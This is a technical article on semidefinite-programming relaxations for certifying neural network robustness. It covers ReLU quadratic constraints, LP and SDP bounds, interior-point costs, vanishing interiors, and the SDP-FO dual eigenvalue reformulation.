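# First-order solvers for large semidefinite programs in neural network verification

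## The verification problem and its semidefinite relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The best-studied case is image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed almost imperceptibly to make the classifier mislabel them. Defences supported only by testing have a poor record. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recall that a single group broke seven defences published at one conference that year. A proof would guarantee robustness to the kind of attack it covers.

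Some proof methods use semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. These methods can give useful proofs even for networks that were not trained with verification in mind, but the standard algorithms run out of memory on all but small networks. First-order solvers, which use only gradients, can handle much larger ones. These solvers all start from the same optimisation problem.

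### Networks, specifications and robustness

A feedforward ReLU network turns an input x₀, such as the pixel values of an image, into a sequence of layers by the rule

xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of learned weights, bᵢ is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU(y) = max(y, 0) replaces each negative entry with zero. The numbers in the layers are called activations. Stacking the input and all the activations gives a vector x of length N. For example, N = 1,134 for a network that reads 784-pixel images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. A classifier computes one score per class as a linear function of the last layer and outputs the class with the highest score.

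A specification is the property to be proved, written as φ(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed input x. For robustness, φ(x) is a wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so a ten-class problem gives nine specifications per image. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, merge them into a single problem by adding a binary variable for each wrong class, which matters for datasets with hundreds or thousands of classes.

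The allowed inputs usually form a small ball around a clean image. In the ℓ∞ version, each pixel may change by at most ε. In the ℓ2 version, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most ρ, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Raghunathan and colleagues note that many successful attacks use changes that are clearly visible but inconspicuous, and proofs about a small ball do not cover those.

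The function φ can be nonlinear. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) also covers the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an image from a short code. The specification requires the squared error of the rebuilt image to stay below a threshold when the code changes slightly, which makes φ quadratic.

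### Bounds from below and from above

Let opt be the largest value of φ(x) over all vectors x that the network can produce from an allowed input. The specification holds exactly when opt ≤ 0, but no known method computes opt efficiently.

An attack gives a lower bound on opt, because every value of φ it reaches is attained by an allowed input. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction that raises φ and projects it back into the allowed set after each step. An input where φ is positive is a counterexample, but a negative value doesn't prove that none exists, because a better attack might still find one.

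A relaxation replaces the set of possible activation vectors with a larger set over which maximising is easy. The maximum over this larger set is an upper bound on opt, so if it is at most 0, the specification holds. If it is positive, either the specification is violated or the relaxation is too loose, and *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

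A sound verifier never declares a false specification proved, and a complete one also settles every case, given enough time. Relaxations are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers use mixed-integer programming or logical solvers, and their worst-case running time is exponential because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons, using Reluplex, an early solver.

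PGD accuracy is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under the attack. Verified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves safe. True robust accuracy lies between the two, so a sound verifier's verified accuracy cannot exceed PGD accuracy.

### Writing the ReLU with quadratic constraints

The ReLU is the only thing that makes the set of possible activation vectors awkward. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the observation that z = max(y, 0) holds exactly when

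z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) ≤ 0.

The two linear inequalities make z and z − y non-negative, so if their product is at most zero, it must equal zero. Then z is either 0 or y, and because it is at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two. The same approach extends to other piecewise-linear activations. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) covers units with slope α on one side of zero and slope β on the other, for which the quadratic condition becomes (z − αy)(z − βy) = 0.

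A further quadratic inequality comes from bounds. If an activation a always lies between ℓ and u, then (a − ℓ)(a − u) ≤ 0, or

a² ≤ (ℓ + u)a − ℓu.

For the input layer of an ℓ∞ problem, this inequality defines the ball. An ℓ2 ball needs only one quadratic inequality for the whole input, as in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023). At hidden layers, the bound inequalities are redundant in the exact problem because the activations already satisfy them. They are no longer redundant after the relaxation, where they keep the squares of the activations small. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out at the intermediate layers, their method failed to certify more than 90% of the test points.

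These bounds must be computed before the solver starts. Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It finds the largest possible input to a unit by multiplying each positive weight by the upper bound of its activation and each negative weight by the lower bound, then adding the results. Swapping the bounds gives the smallest input, and applying the ReLU to both ends gives the interval for the next layer. The method treats each unit separately, so it overstates the range of values the units can take together. For example, if two inputs lie in [−ε, ε], it gives both their sum and their difference the interval [−2ε, 2ε], although the sum and difference can never both equal 2ε.

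*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two lines over its input interval. For an interval [ℓ, u] that contains zero, the upper line joins the points (ℓ, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the algorithm picks for each neuron. Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, leaves a single linear function of the input, whose maximum over a ball has a closed formula. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about one minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

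Known bounds also simplify the problem. If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. The unit is linear in both cases, so it needs no relaxation. Boyer and colleagues remove these stable neurons from the problem.

### From products to a matrix

Maximising φ under these constraints is still hard, because the products in them make the feasible set non-convex. The next step is to replace each product with a new variable. Let v be the vector x with a 1 placed in front, and let P = vvᵀ, the (N + 1) × (N + 1) matrix of all products of two entries of v. The first row of P holds the activations and the rest holds their products. Every constraint above, and every linear or quadratic φ, is then linear in the entries of P. For instance, z² − zy ≤ 0 becomes the condition that one entry of P is no larger than a weighted sum of others.

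All the difficulty now sits in the requirement that P really be a table of products. A symmetric matrix P has the form vvᵀ, with a leading 1 in v, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one. Positive semidefinite means that wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w, or equivalently that P has no negative eigenvalue. The set of such matrices is convex: the average of two of them is another. The rank condition spoils this, since the average of two rank-one matrices generally has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition and keep everything else, and the result is the SDP relaxation:

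maximise φ, written as a linear function of P, subject to the linear constraints on P, P₁₁ = 1, and P positive semidefinite.

The relaxation's optimum is at least opt, because every actual activation vector still gives a feasible P. The difference between the two optima is the relaxation gap. Chiu and Zhang show that limiting the rank of P to at most r gives a range of problems, from the exact problem at r = 1 to the 2018 relaxation at r = N + 1.

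A positive semidefinite matrix is always a table of dot products between vectors, so the relaxation replaces each activation, a number, with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e, and the value of an activation is the dot product of its vector with e. If all the vectors are parallel to e, this is the original problem. The relaxation also allows vectors that point in other directions, and the constraint z² = zy then means that the vector z is perpendicular to z − y.

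### Why linear programs fall short

The LP relaxation is an older alternative that takes less compute. It encloses each ReLU in the triangle formed by the lines z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and the upper line that CROWN uses. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but relaxing several units separately does not always give the tightest relaxation of them together, as a small example from Raghunathan and colleagues shows. The example has two inputs a₁ and a₂ in [−ε, ε] and maximises z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) and z₂ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂). The true maximum is 2ε.

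In the LP, the upper lines give z₁ ≤ (a₁ + a₂ + 2ε)/2 and z₂ ≤ (a₁ − a₂ + 2ε)/2, so z₁ + z₂ is at most a₁ + 2ε and the LP bound is 3ε. In the SDP, a₁ and a₂ are vectors of length at most ε. The perpendicularity condition puts z₁ on the sphere that has the vector a₁ + a₂ as its diameter. The component of z₁ along the unit vector that represents the constant 1 is therefore at most half the component of a₁ + a₂ plus half its length. The same holds for z₂ with a₁ − a₂. Adding the two bounds gives at most ε plus half the combined length of a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. These two vectors are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides no longer than ε, so by the parallelogram law their lengths add up to at most 2√2·ε. The SDP bound is therefore (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε.

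The SDP relaxation's advantage over the LP relaxation grows with network size. For a network with d inputs in [−1, 1], m hidden units and random weights of +1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the LP bound on the sum of the hidden activations is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m).

The LP loses accuracy at every unit whose input interval contains zero, and it cannot recover any of that loss by relating units to one another. A network trained against the LP bound has few units that switch on or off within the ball, but a verification-agnostic network, trained without regard to how it will be verified, usually has many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical input, 20% of hidden units switch in an LP-trained network and 75% in a network trained by another method. Solving the LP exactly does not help much.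 On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Salman and colleagues found a PGD accuracy of about 84% but could verify only about 38%.

Developers can sometimes avoid the need for a tight relaxation by training networks that are easy to verify. Salman and colleagues grant that a loose relaxation is no obstacle to training a network with good verified accuracy, and they point to interval arithmetic, a very loose method that has produced strong results when built into training. Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons why this is not always enough. Training for verifiability rules out procedures that produce robust networks whose robustness is hard to prove. Production systems often have pipelines that are hard to change. And sometimes the specification itself contains a learned network, such as a generative model that describes realistic changes of lighting or skin tone, which the verifier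 must handle however carefully the developers trained the classifier. This last reason seems the hardest to get around.

### Why a dual point is already a proof

The SDP relaxation has a dual problem, whose variables are multipliers on the constraints. Each constraint has the form q(x) ≤ 0 and gets a non-negative multiplier, called λ for constraints that describe the network and κ for bounds on activations. The Lagrangian L(x) is φ(x) minus the sum of each multiplier times its q(x). For activations that the network can produce, every q(x) is zero or negative, so φ(x) ≤ L(x). If a number t satisfies L(x) ≤ t for every vector x, including vectors the network cannot produce, then φ(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ t for those it can produce, and therefore opt ≤ t.

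The difference t − L(x) is a quadratic polynomial in x, so it is nonnegative for every x exactly when its symmetric coefficient matrix, of order N + 1, is positive semidefinite. Multipliers and a t that satisfy this condition form a feasible dual point, and the dual problem is to find the feasible point with the smallest t.

A single unit is enough to show how this works. Let z = ReLU(a) with a between −1 and 1, and let the specification be that z never exceeds 1.2. The constraints needed are z² − za ≤ 0 and a² − 1 ≤ 0, so L = z − λ(z² − za) − κ(a² − 1). With λ = 1 and κ = ½, a little algebra gives

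1 − L = ½(1 − z)² + ½(z − a)².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares and is never negative, so z ≤ 1 and the specification holds. Anyone can check this without knowing how the multipliers were found. With the worse choice λ = κ = 1, the smallest valid t is 4/3. The bound z ≤ 4/3 is true but too weak to prove the specification. The difference of 1/3 between the best bound the relaxation allows and the bound the solver reached is an optimisation gap. The relaxation gap in this example is zero.

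The same reasoning holds with thousands of multipliers, which is why solvers for verification can work in the dual and stop early. Dathathri and colleagues rely on this because they need only a bound below zero, not the optimal matrix P. An unfinished search over matrices P gives no such guarantee. Any allowed P that is not optimal gives a value below the optimum of the relaxation, and possibly below opt, so it proves nothing about the network.

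## Why interior-point solvers run out of memory and time

Any feasible dual point proves a bound, but a solver has to find one that gives a tight bound. Most general-purpose SDP solvers, including the commercial package MOSEK, use interior-point methods, which are accurate and reliable on small problems. The time and memory these methods need grow steeply with the size of the matrix and the number of constraints, and published estimates of these requirements for neural networks differ by several powers of the network's size.

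### One interior-point iteration

In standard form, the relaxation minimises ⟨C, P⟩ subject to ⟨Aᵢ, P⟩ = bᵢ for i = 1, …, m, where P is a positive semidefinite matrix of order n = N + 1. ⟨A, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and P, and C holds the coefficients of −φ. Adding a slack variable, a non-negative number equal to the difference between the two sides, turns each inequality into an equation.

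An interior-point method replaces the condition that P be positive semidefinite with a barrier term in the objective, −μ log det P. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the barrier grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, which keeps P strictly inside the feasible set. The solver approximately minimises the sum, reduces μ and repeats. As μ shrinks, the minimiser approaches a solution of the original problem.

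Each round takes a step of Newton's method, which approximates the barrier by a quadratic function around the current P and moves to the minimum of the result without violating the equations. Setting the derivative to zero gives the step

Δ = P + (1/μ) P (Σⱼ yⱼAⱼ − C) P,

with one unknown multiplier yⱼ per equation. The step leaves the equations intact if ⟨Aᵢ, Δ⟩ = 0 for every i. Substituting Δ into these conditions gives m linear equations for the m multipliers:

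Hy = r, where Hᵢⱼ = ⟨Aᵢ, PAⱼP⟩.

The solver builds H, factors it into a triangular matrix times its transpose, solves for y and computes Δ. Slack variables only add to the diagonal of H. Primal-dual solvers such as MOSEK update the dual variables in the same step and use a slightly different matrix, which also has one row per constraint.

Because P is dense, H is usually dense even when each Aᵢ has few non-zero entries. The solver therefore stores about n² numbers for P and m² for H. In each iteration, computing PAⱼP for every j takes m multiplications of n × n matrices, or about mn³ operations. Taking the inner product of each result with every Aᵢ takes m²n² operations, and factoring H takes m³. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (2021), a survey of large-scale methods, gives the same operation and memory counts. It puts the practical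 range on an ordinary computer at n below a few hundred and m below a few thousand.

Interior-point solvers usually need only a few tens of iterations in practice, and the worst-case count in *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023) grows only as √n times the logarithm of the required accuracy. But H depends on P, so the solver has to build and factor H again at each iteration. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) gives these changing systems as the drawback of interior-point methods.

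### How many constraints the relaxation has

Dathathri and colleagues built SDP-FO, the first-order solver that later sections describe, and motivate it by stating that interior-point methods need on the order of n⁴ memory and n⁶ time. These figures follow from the formulas above if the number of constraints m is of order n², about the number of entries in P. Then m² is of order n⁴, and both m²n² and m³ are of order n⁶.

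The paper's own formulation of the relaxation has far fewer constraints than that. Each hidden unit has four (z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, the quadratic ReLU condition and the bound inequality), and each input pixel has only the bound inequality. So m is at most about 4n, memory grows as n², and work grows as n⁴.

A solver can do better still by using the form of the constraints. Each one is a product of two linear functions of the activations. The bound inequality, for example, is (a − ℓ)(a − u) ≤ 0. Writing the two functions as pᵢᵀv and qᵢᵀv, where v is the activation vector with a leading 1, gives

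Hᵢⱼ = ½[(pᵢᵀPpⱼ)(qᵢᵀPqⱼ) + (pᵢᵀPqⱼ)(qᵢᵀPpⱼ)].

The solver can compute all these products in about mn² + m²n operations, which brings an iteration down to order n³. So n³ is as valid a figure for this relaxation as n⁶, the worst case for a general SDP. The quartic memory can still arise if a modelling tool passes the solver the problem in the opposite form, with every entry of P as a free unknown, because H then has a row for each entry.

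The network with 1,134 activations from the previous section gives a rough check. It has 784 inputs and 350 hidden units, so m is 784 + 4 × 350 = 2,184. In double precision, P takes about 10 MB and H about 38 MB, whereas n⁴ numbers would take 13 terabytes. The general formula gives about 9 × 10¹² operations per iteration, which takes a minute and a half at 10¹¹ operations per second, so twenty iterations would take half an hour. Dathathri and colleagues quote 25 minutes for an interior-point solution on networks of this size with a four-core processor, which fits the smaller estimate and rules out the larger.

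### The arithmetic for 10,000 activations

Dathathri and colleagues state that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. The matrix P has 10⁸ entries, and squaring that gives 10¹⁶. Storing that many entries takes 10 petabytes at one byte each, or 80 in double precision. With four constraints per activation, however, H has order 40,000, so in double precision P takes 0.8 GB and H takes 12.8 GB. A solver keeps several working copies of each, but a large server can hold them.

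Time is a tighter limit than memory. The general formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per iteration. At 10¹² operations per second, a fair rate for dense matrix arithmetic on a large server, one iteration would take more than two days, and thirty would take ten weeks for a single specification. The factored form of H reduces the count to roughly 10¹⁴ operations per iteration, so thirty iterations take less than an hour. Nine specifications per image would then take most of a working day, and the 500 test images that Dathathri and colleagues use would take several months.

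This estimate is for the plain relaxation. Users can tighten the bounds by adding constraints, and the most effective ones are products of pairs of linear inequalities, whose number grows with the square of the number of units. With 10,000 activations there are about 5 × 10⁷ pairs. Adding one constraint for 1% of them brings m to over 500,000 and H to more than 2 terabytes. The petabyte figure is therefore wrong for the plain relaxation, but tightening the relaxation pushes memory use toward that scale.

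Faster interior-point methods exist. *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) lowers the theoretical cost per iteration to mn² + m^ω + n^ω, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent (3 for the schoolbook method). *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024) solves the Newton system iteratively, and its time per step grew as n³ in experiments both with m = 20n and with m close to n²/2. It relies on the solution having low rank and still works with n × n matrices.

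First-order solvers can also need too much memory and time. *Accelerated first-order methods for a class of semidefinite programs* (2022) reports tests of the general-purpose first-order solver SCS on problems with a matrix of order about 10,000 and only ten constraints. SCS used more than 70 GB and did not finish one iteration within 10,000 seconds. The Newton system would have been trivial with ten constraints, so the obstacle was the size of the matrix variable.

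### MOSEK on a 64-core machine

Chiu and Zhang remark that a classifier with one layer of 200 ReLUs on MNIST leads to a 986 × 986 matrix, which is close to the limit of solvers like MOSEK. That matrix takes less than 8 MB, so running time must be what limits the solvers. More recent measurements on larger networks show that this is not a hard limit.

In 2026, Boyer and colleagues ran MOSEK on a 64-core machine with 264 GB of memory to compare four formulations on three networks. Two of the networks, 9x100 and 9x200, classify MNIST digits and have nine layers of 100 and 200 units respectively. The third, FCNNA, classifies CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The first formulation is the original relaxation, with a single matrix. The second uses chordal decomposition, which splits the matrix into smaller ones that each cover two consecutive layers. The third adds 10% of the possible product constraints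 to the second. These three need a separate program for every wrong class. The fourth, their own, merges the classes into one program and includes 60% to 100% of the product constraints.

| Network | Undivided matrix | Split by layers | Split, with 10% of products | Classes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x100, ε = 0.026 | 6,717 s | 559 s (41 of 96) | 3,699 s (41 of 96) | 5,896 s (25 of 96) |
| 9x200, ε = 0.015 | 48,817 s | 906 s (56 of 100) | 12,184 s (56 of 100) | 5,054 s (71 of 100) |
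| FCNNA, ε = 0.001 | solver failed | 72,136 s | 92,776 s | 2,091 s (121 of 139) |

The times are averages per image over all classes, and the brackets give the number of correctly classified images that each formulation proved robust. Solving with the undivided matrix was so slow that Boyer and colleagues tried it on only 30 images per MNIST network. For FCNNA, they ran the two split formulations on a single image, and the solver failed on the undivided formulation.

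With the undivided matrix, one image takes almost two hours on 9x100 and over thirteen on 9x200, a ratio of 7.3. The general work formula, with four constraints per hidden unit and one per pixel, gives 7.5. The agreement is partly luck, because the count ignores neurons that preprocessing removes, but it suggests that building H takes most of the time here. Splitting the matrix cuts the time by a factor of 12 on 9x100 and 54 on 9x200. Adding the product constraints then raises it by factors of 7 and 13, and at 10% they certified no additional images.

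Merging helps most when there are many classes. Without merging, FCNNA needs 99 programs per image, and on the one image tested the merged program was about 35 times faster than the quickest alternative. Boyer and colleagues say that time grows exponentially with the number of classes, though one program per wrong class would imply linear growth. They trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 classes from a combined dataset, and the merged program's time stayed roughly flat while the time of the split version with products rose steeply.

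With ten classes, the merged program is slower than the plain split version. On 9x100 it is ten times slower and also proves fewer images robust. The exact merged problem has the same optimum as the worst single class, but its relaxation may have a different one.

Pruning the stable neurons causes part of the loss in tightness. Writing an always-active unit as a linear function of earlier layers shrinks the matrices, but the ReLU conditions in the next layer then contain products that are missing from the split matrices, so the program can only bound them. Pruning cut the solution time by more than half for the split version with products. The bound loosened less in networks with a larger share of always-active units.

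With a large machine and careful reformulation, interior-point solvers can handle networks of a few thousand activations, taking minutes to hours per image. FCNNA's result of 121 out of 139 is for a perturbation of only ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

### When the feasible set has no interior

Interior-point methods also need at least one feasible P whose eigenvalues are all positive, because the barrier is finite only when they are. An SDP that has such a P is strictly feasible. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi et al., 2025) reports that the relaxation loses this property as networks get deeper.

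Their test computes the largest possible smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P. If this value is positive, the relaxation is strictly feasible. They trained networks of 2 to 16 layers with 20 units each on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. They ran the test in 512-bit arithmetic on 50 instances for each depth and dataset. On MNIST, this value averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two layers, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for four, 8 × 10⁻⁸ for six and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for eight. At ten layers the average was zero up to numerical error, and the solver finished only 18% of the instances. The solver finished none at sixteen layers.

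Ueda and colleagues also tested four networks from earlier verification papers and conclude that all of them lack an interior. This evidence is weaker because they solved one instance per network in ordinary double precision, and the results range from −1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The true value cannot be negative, so the numerical error is about as large as the positive results. Those positive results are also larger than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that counts as strictly feasible for the small two-layer networks.

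One of the two explanations concerns units that are inactive for every allowed input. If the upper bound u of such a unit is zero, the bound inequality forces its diagonal entry in P to zero. Because P is positive semidefinite, it then has a zero eigenvalue. Preprocessing removes the units whose computed bound is zero, but finding every inactive unit is as hard as exact verification. This proof does not cover the units that preprocessing misses, because their computed bound is positive and the relaxation may leave their diagonal entries positive too.

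The other explanation is a theorem that the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most the squared length of any unit's weights and offset, times a factor that depends on the earlier layers. A single unit with a tiny weights and offset can therefore leave the feasible set with very little interior. But the factor usually grows with depth, so the theorem alone does not explain why deeper networks fare worse.

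Ueda and colleagues then tried five remedies on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 units per layer:

- allowing the ReLU equation an error of up to 0.01
- replacing the ReLU with a slightly larger region based on the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs
- rescaling P by the activation bounds
- rescaling the weights so that no unit has very small ones
- deleting the bound inequalities at the hidden layers

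A problem counted as solved if the primal and dual objectives came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The original relaxation succeeded on 98% of instances at eight layers, 14% at ten and none at twelve. Tolerating an error in the ReLU equation raised this to 100% at ten layers, 78% at twelve and 24% at sixteen. Deleting the bounds did best, with 100% at ten and twelve layers and 66% at sixteen. The other three remedies barely helped, including the weight rescaling motivated by the theorem.

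Ueda and colleagues call the hidden-layer bounds useless and even harmful, because removing them hardly changed the average optimum. This seems to contradict Raghunathan and colleagues, who failed to certify more than 90% of test points without the bounds. But Ueda and colleagues could compare optima only on instances that every method solved, and those networks were mostly shallow and had 20 units per layer. Raghunathan and colleagues counted proofs on networks with hundreds of units. The bounds may well matter more in these larger networks, so deleting them could lose many proofs.

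The vanishing interior cannot fully explain the failures. With the hidden bounds deleted, the eigenvalue test on small images still gave zero, up to numerical error, at twelve layers, yet the solver handled every full-size instance at that depth. The choice of solver also matters. Ueda and colleagues avoided MOSEK because its tolerances allow small constraint violations, and they saw equality constraints violated by about 10⁻⁶. That tolerance may be why Boyer and colleagues could solve nine-layer networks with it. Facial reduction, a standard fix, rewrites a degenerate SDP as a smaller equivalent one that has an interior. But it requires solving further SDPs that can themselves be unstable, and Ueda and colleagues did not pursue it.

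They expect first-order solvers to do even worse because these solvers lack second-order information, but they did not test any. A one-variable example shows the difficulty in the dual. Suppose the bounds on a unit force z² ≤ 0, and we maximize φ = z. The true maximum is 0. With multiplier κ, the Lagrangian z − κz² has maximum 1/(4κ), so the bound is above 0 for every finite κ and approaches 0 only as κ grows without limit.

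The full relaxation can behave the same way. Its feasible set is bounded, which guarantees that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, but without an interior there may be no finite multipliers that reach the optimum. A dual solver may then need very large multipliers and many steps to get close.

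## Turning the dual into an eigenvalue problem

In the dual of the relaxation, a symmetric matrix of order N + 1, built from the multipliers, must be positive semidefinite, which is hard to enforce. Dathathri and colleagues designed SDP-FO to remove this constraint. The solver takes any non-negative multipliers, computes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix and, if it is negative, raises the bound by enough to compensate. The remaining problem is a minimisation over non-negative numbers, which a gradient method can handle by resetting negative entries to zero after each step.

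A single unit illustrates the derivation. Let z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and let φ = z − x be the function to bound. This function is 0 for x ≥ 0 and −x for x < 0, so its true maximum is 1, at x = −1.

### The Lagrangian with rescaled activations

SDP-FO starts from bounds ℓ ≤ a ≤ u on every activation a, computed with interval arithmetic or CROWN. It rescales each activation by writing a = m + rx, where m is the midpoint of the interval and r is half its width, so that x lies between −1 and 1. (If r is zero, the activation is a constant rather than a variable.) The bound inequality (a − ℓ)(a − u) ≤ 0 then becomes r²(x² − 1) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ 1. The other constraints stay linear or quadratic, with different coefficients. Below, x denotes the vector of all N rescaled activations.

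In the example, x already has the right range. The unit's output z lies between 0 and 1, but the looser interval [−1, 1] is also valid and keeps the numbers simple.

With the constraints written as qⱼ(x) ≤ 0 and a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 for each, the Lagrangian is again

L(x, λ) = φ(x) − Σⱼ λⱼqⱼ(x).

Every term is at most quadratic in x, so collecting the terms gives

L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½xᵀH(λ)x,

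where c is a number, g is a vector of length N and H is a symmetric N × N matrix. Their entries are affine functions of λ, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the multipliers. A quadratic φ, such as the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, contributes to H even when all the multipliers are zero.

Subtracting the constraint terms keeps L at or above φ for activations that the network can produce. The Lagrangian printed by Dathathri and colleagues adds them instead, which would invalidate the proof. For example, take φ = z, where z can reach 1, with multiplier 1 on the constraint −z ≤ 0. Adding the constraint term gives z − z = 0, which is not a valid upper bound on z. Subtracting it gives 2z, whose maximum of 2 is a valid but loose bound. The plus sign is almost certainly a typo, because the solver's bounds on ten test cases were just above the optimum that MOSEK found.

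For φ = z − x, the example uses a single multiplier λc, on z(z − x) ≤ 0. Then

L = z − x − λc(z² − zx).

The constant c is zero, the linear coefficients are −1 for x and 1 for z, and H has the rows (0, λc) and (λc, −2λc).

### From a quadratic polynomial to a matrix condition

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is an upper bound on opt. Computing that maximum exactly is hard because H usually has positive eigenvalues, which give L many local maxima on the box. SDP-FO relaxes this inner problem the same way the 2018 relaxation relaxes the whole network.

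Let M(λ) be the (N + 1) × (N + 1) matrix with a zero in the top-left corner, g along the rest of the first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Then L = c(λ) + ½⟨M(λ), P⟩, where v and P = vvᵀ are formed from x as before. For any x in the box, P is positive semidefinite and its diagonal entries are at most 1. Maximising this expression over all matrices P with these two properties, whatever their rank, gives an upper bound on the maximum of L over the box.

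Each condition Pᵢᵢ ≤ 1 now gets a multiplier ½κᵢ with κᵢ ≥ 0. There are N + 1 of these, κ₀ for the corner entry and one for each activation. The factor ½ is only for convenience, and because of it the κ = ½ of the earlier one-unit example would be κ = 1 here. With diag(κ) for the diagonal matrix that has κ on its diagonal, the new Lagrangian is

c(λ) + ½Σᵢκᵢ − ½⟨diag(κ) − M(λ), P⟩.

Suppose that diag(κ) − M(λ) has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector w. Then P = s·wwᵀ is positive semidefinite for every s > 0, and the expression grows without limit as s grows. Such multipliers give no bound at all. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalue, its inner product with any positive semidefinite P is at least zero, and the maximum is c(λ) + ½Σκᵢ, at P = 0. The dual problem is therefore to

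minimise c(λ) + ½Σᵢκᵢ over λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, subject to diag(κ) − M(λ) being positive semidefinite.

A reader who distrusts the duality argument can check the result by multiplying out an identity, which holds for every x:

c + ½Σᵢκᵢ − φ(x) = ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v + ½Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ κᵢ(1 − xᵢ²) − Σⱼλⱼqⱼ(x).

The first term on the right is non-negative because the matrix is positive semidefinite, the second because each xᵢ lies in [−1, 1], and the third because the network satisfies its constraints. So φ(x) never exceeds c + ½Σκᵢ.

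The multipliers κ₁ to κ_N are redundant in one sense, because the Lagrangian already contains the bound inequalities with their own multipliers. A multiplier μ on xᵢ² − 1 ≤ 0 has the same effect on the bound as κᵢ = 2μ. The first adds μ to c, the second adds κᵢ/2 = μ to the sum, and both add 2μ to the same diagonal entry of the matrix. Dathathri and colleagues prove that some optimal solution has κ₁ = … = κ_N = 0 whenever the dual attains its optimum. They keep the duplicates because the multipliers on the diagonal make it easy to turn an infeasible point into a feasible one.

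For the example, the example matrix diag(κ) − M, with rows in the order constant, x, z, is

| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | κ₀ | 1 | −1 |
| **x** | 1 | κx | −λc |
| **z** | −1 | −λc | κz + 2λc |

With λc = 0, the bound does not use the fact that z is the ReLU of x. Setting κ = (2, 1, 1) gives eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, so the point is feasible and the bound is ½(2 + 1 + 1) = 2. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound, since z and −x are each at most 1.

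### Paying for a negative eigenvalue

A gradient step on λ and κ will usually leave the matrix with some negative eigenvalues. The textbook remedy is to project back onto the feasible set, but this is expensive for a large matrix. Dathathri and colleagues use the fact that adding the same number to every diagonal entry of a matrix raises every eigenvalue by that number. Let λmin be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ), and let λmin⁻ = min(λmin, 0) be its negative part. Replacing κ by

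κ̂ = κ − λmin⁻·**1**,

where **1** is the vector of ones, lifts the smallest eigenvalue to zero if it was negative and changes nothing otherwise. The new κ̂ is still non-negative, so (λ, κ̂) is a feasible dual point. Its objective value is

f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½Σᵢ[κᵢ − λmin⁻(diag(κ) − M(λ))].

Minimising f over λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, with no other constraint, is the problem that SDP-FO solves.

The new problem has the same optimal value as the old one. Each value of f is the old objective at the repaired point, which is feasible, so f never falls below the optimum of the constrained dual. At a point that was already feasible, λmin⁻ is zero and f equals the old objective, so f gets as low as the constrained dual does. The function f is also convex, because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is a concave function of its entries.

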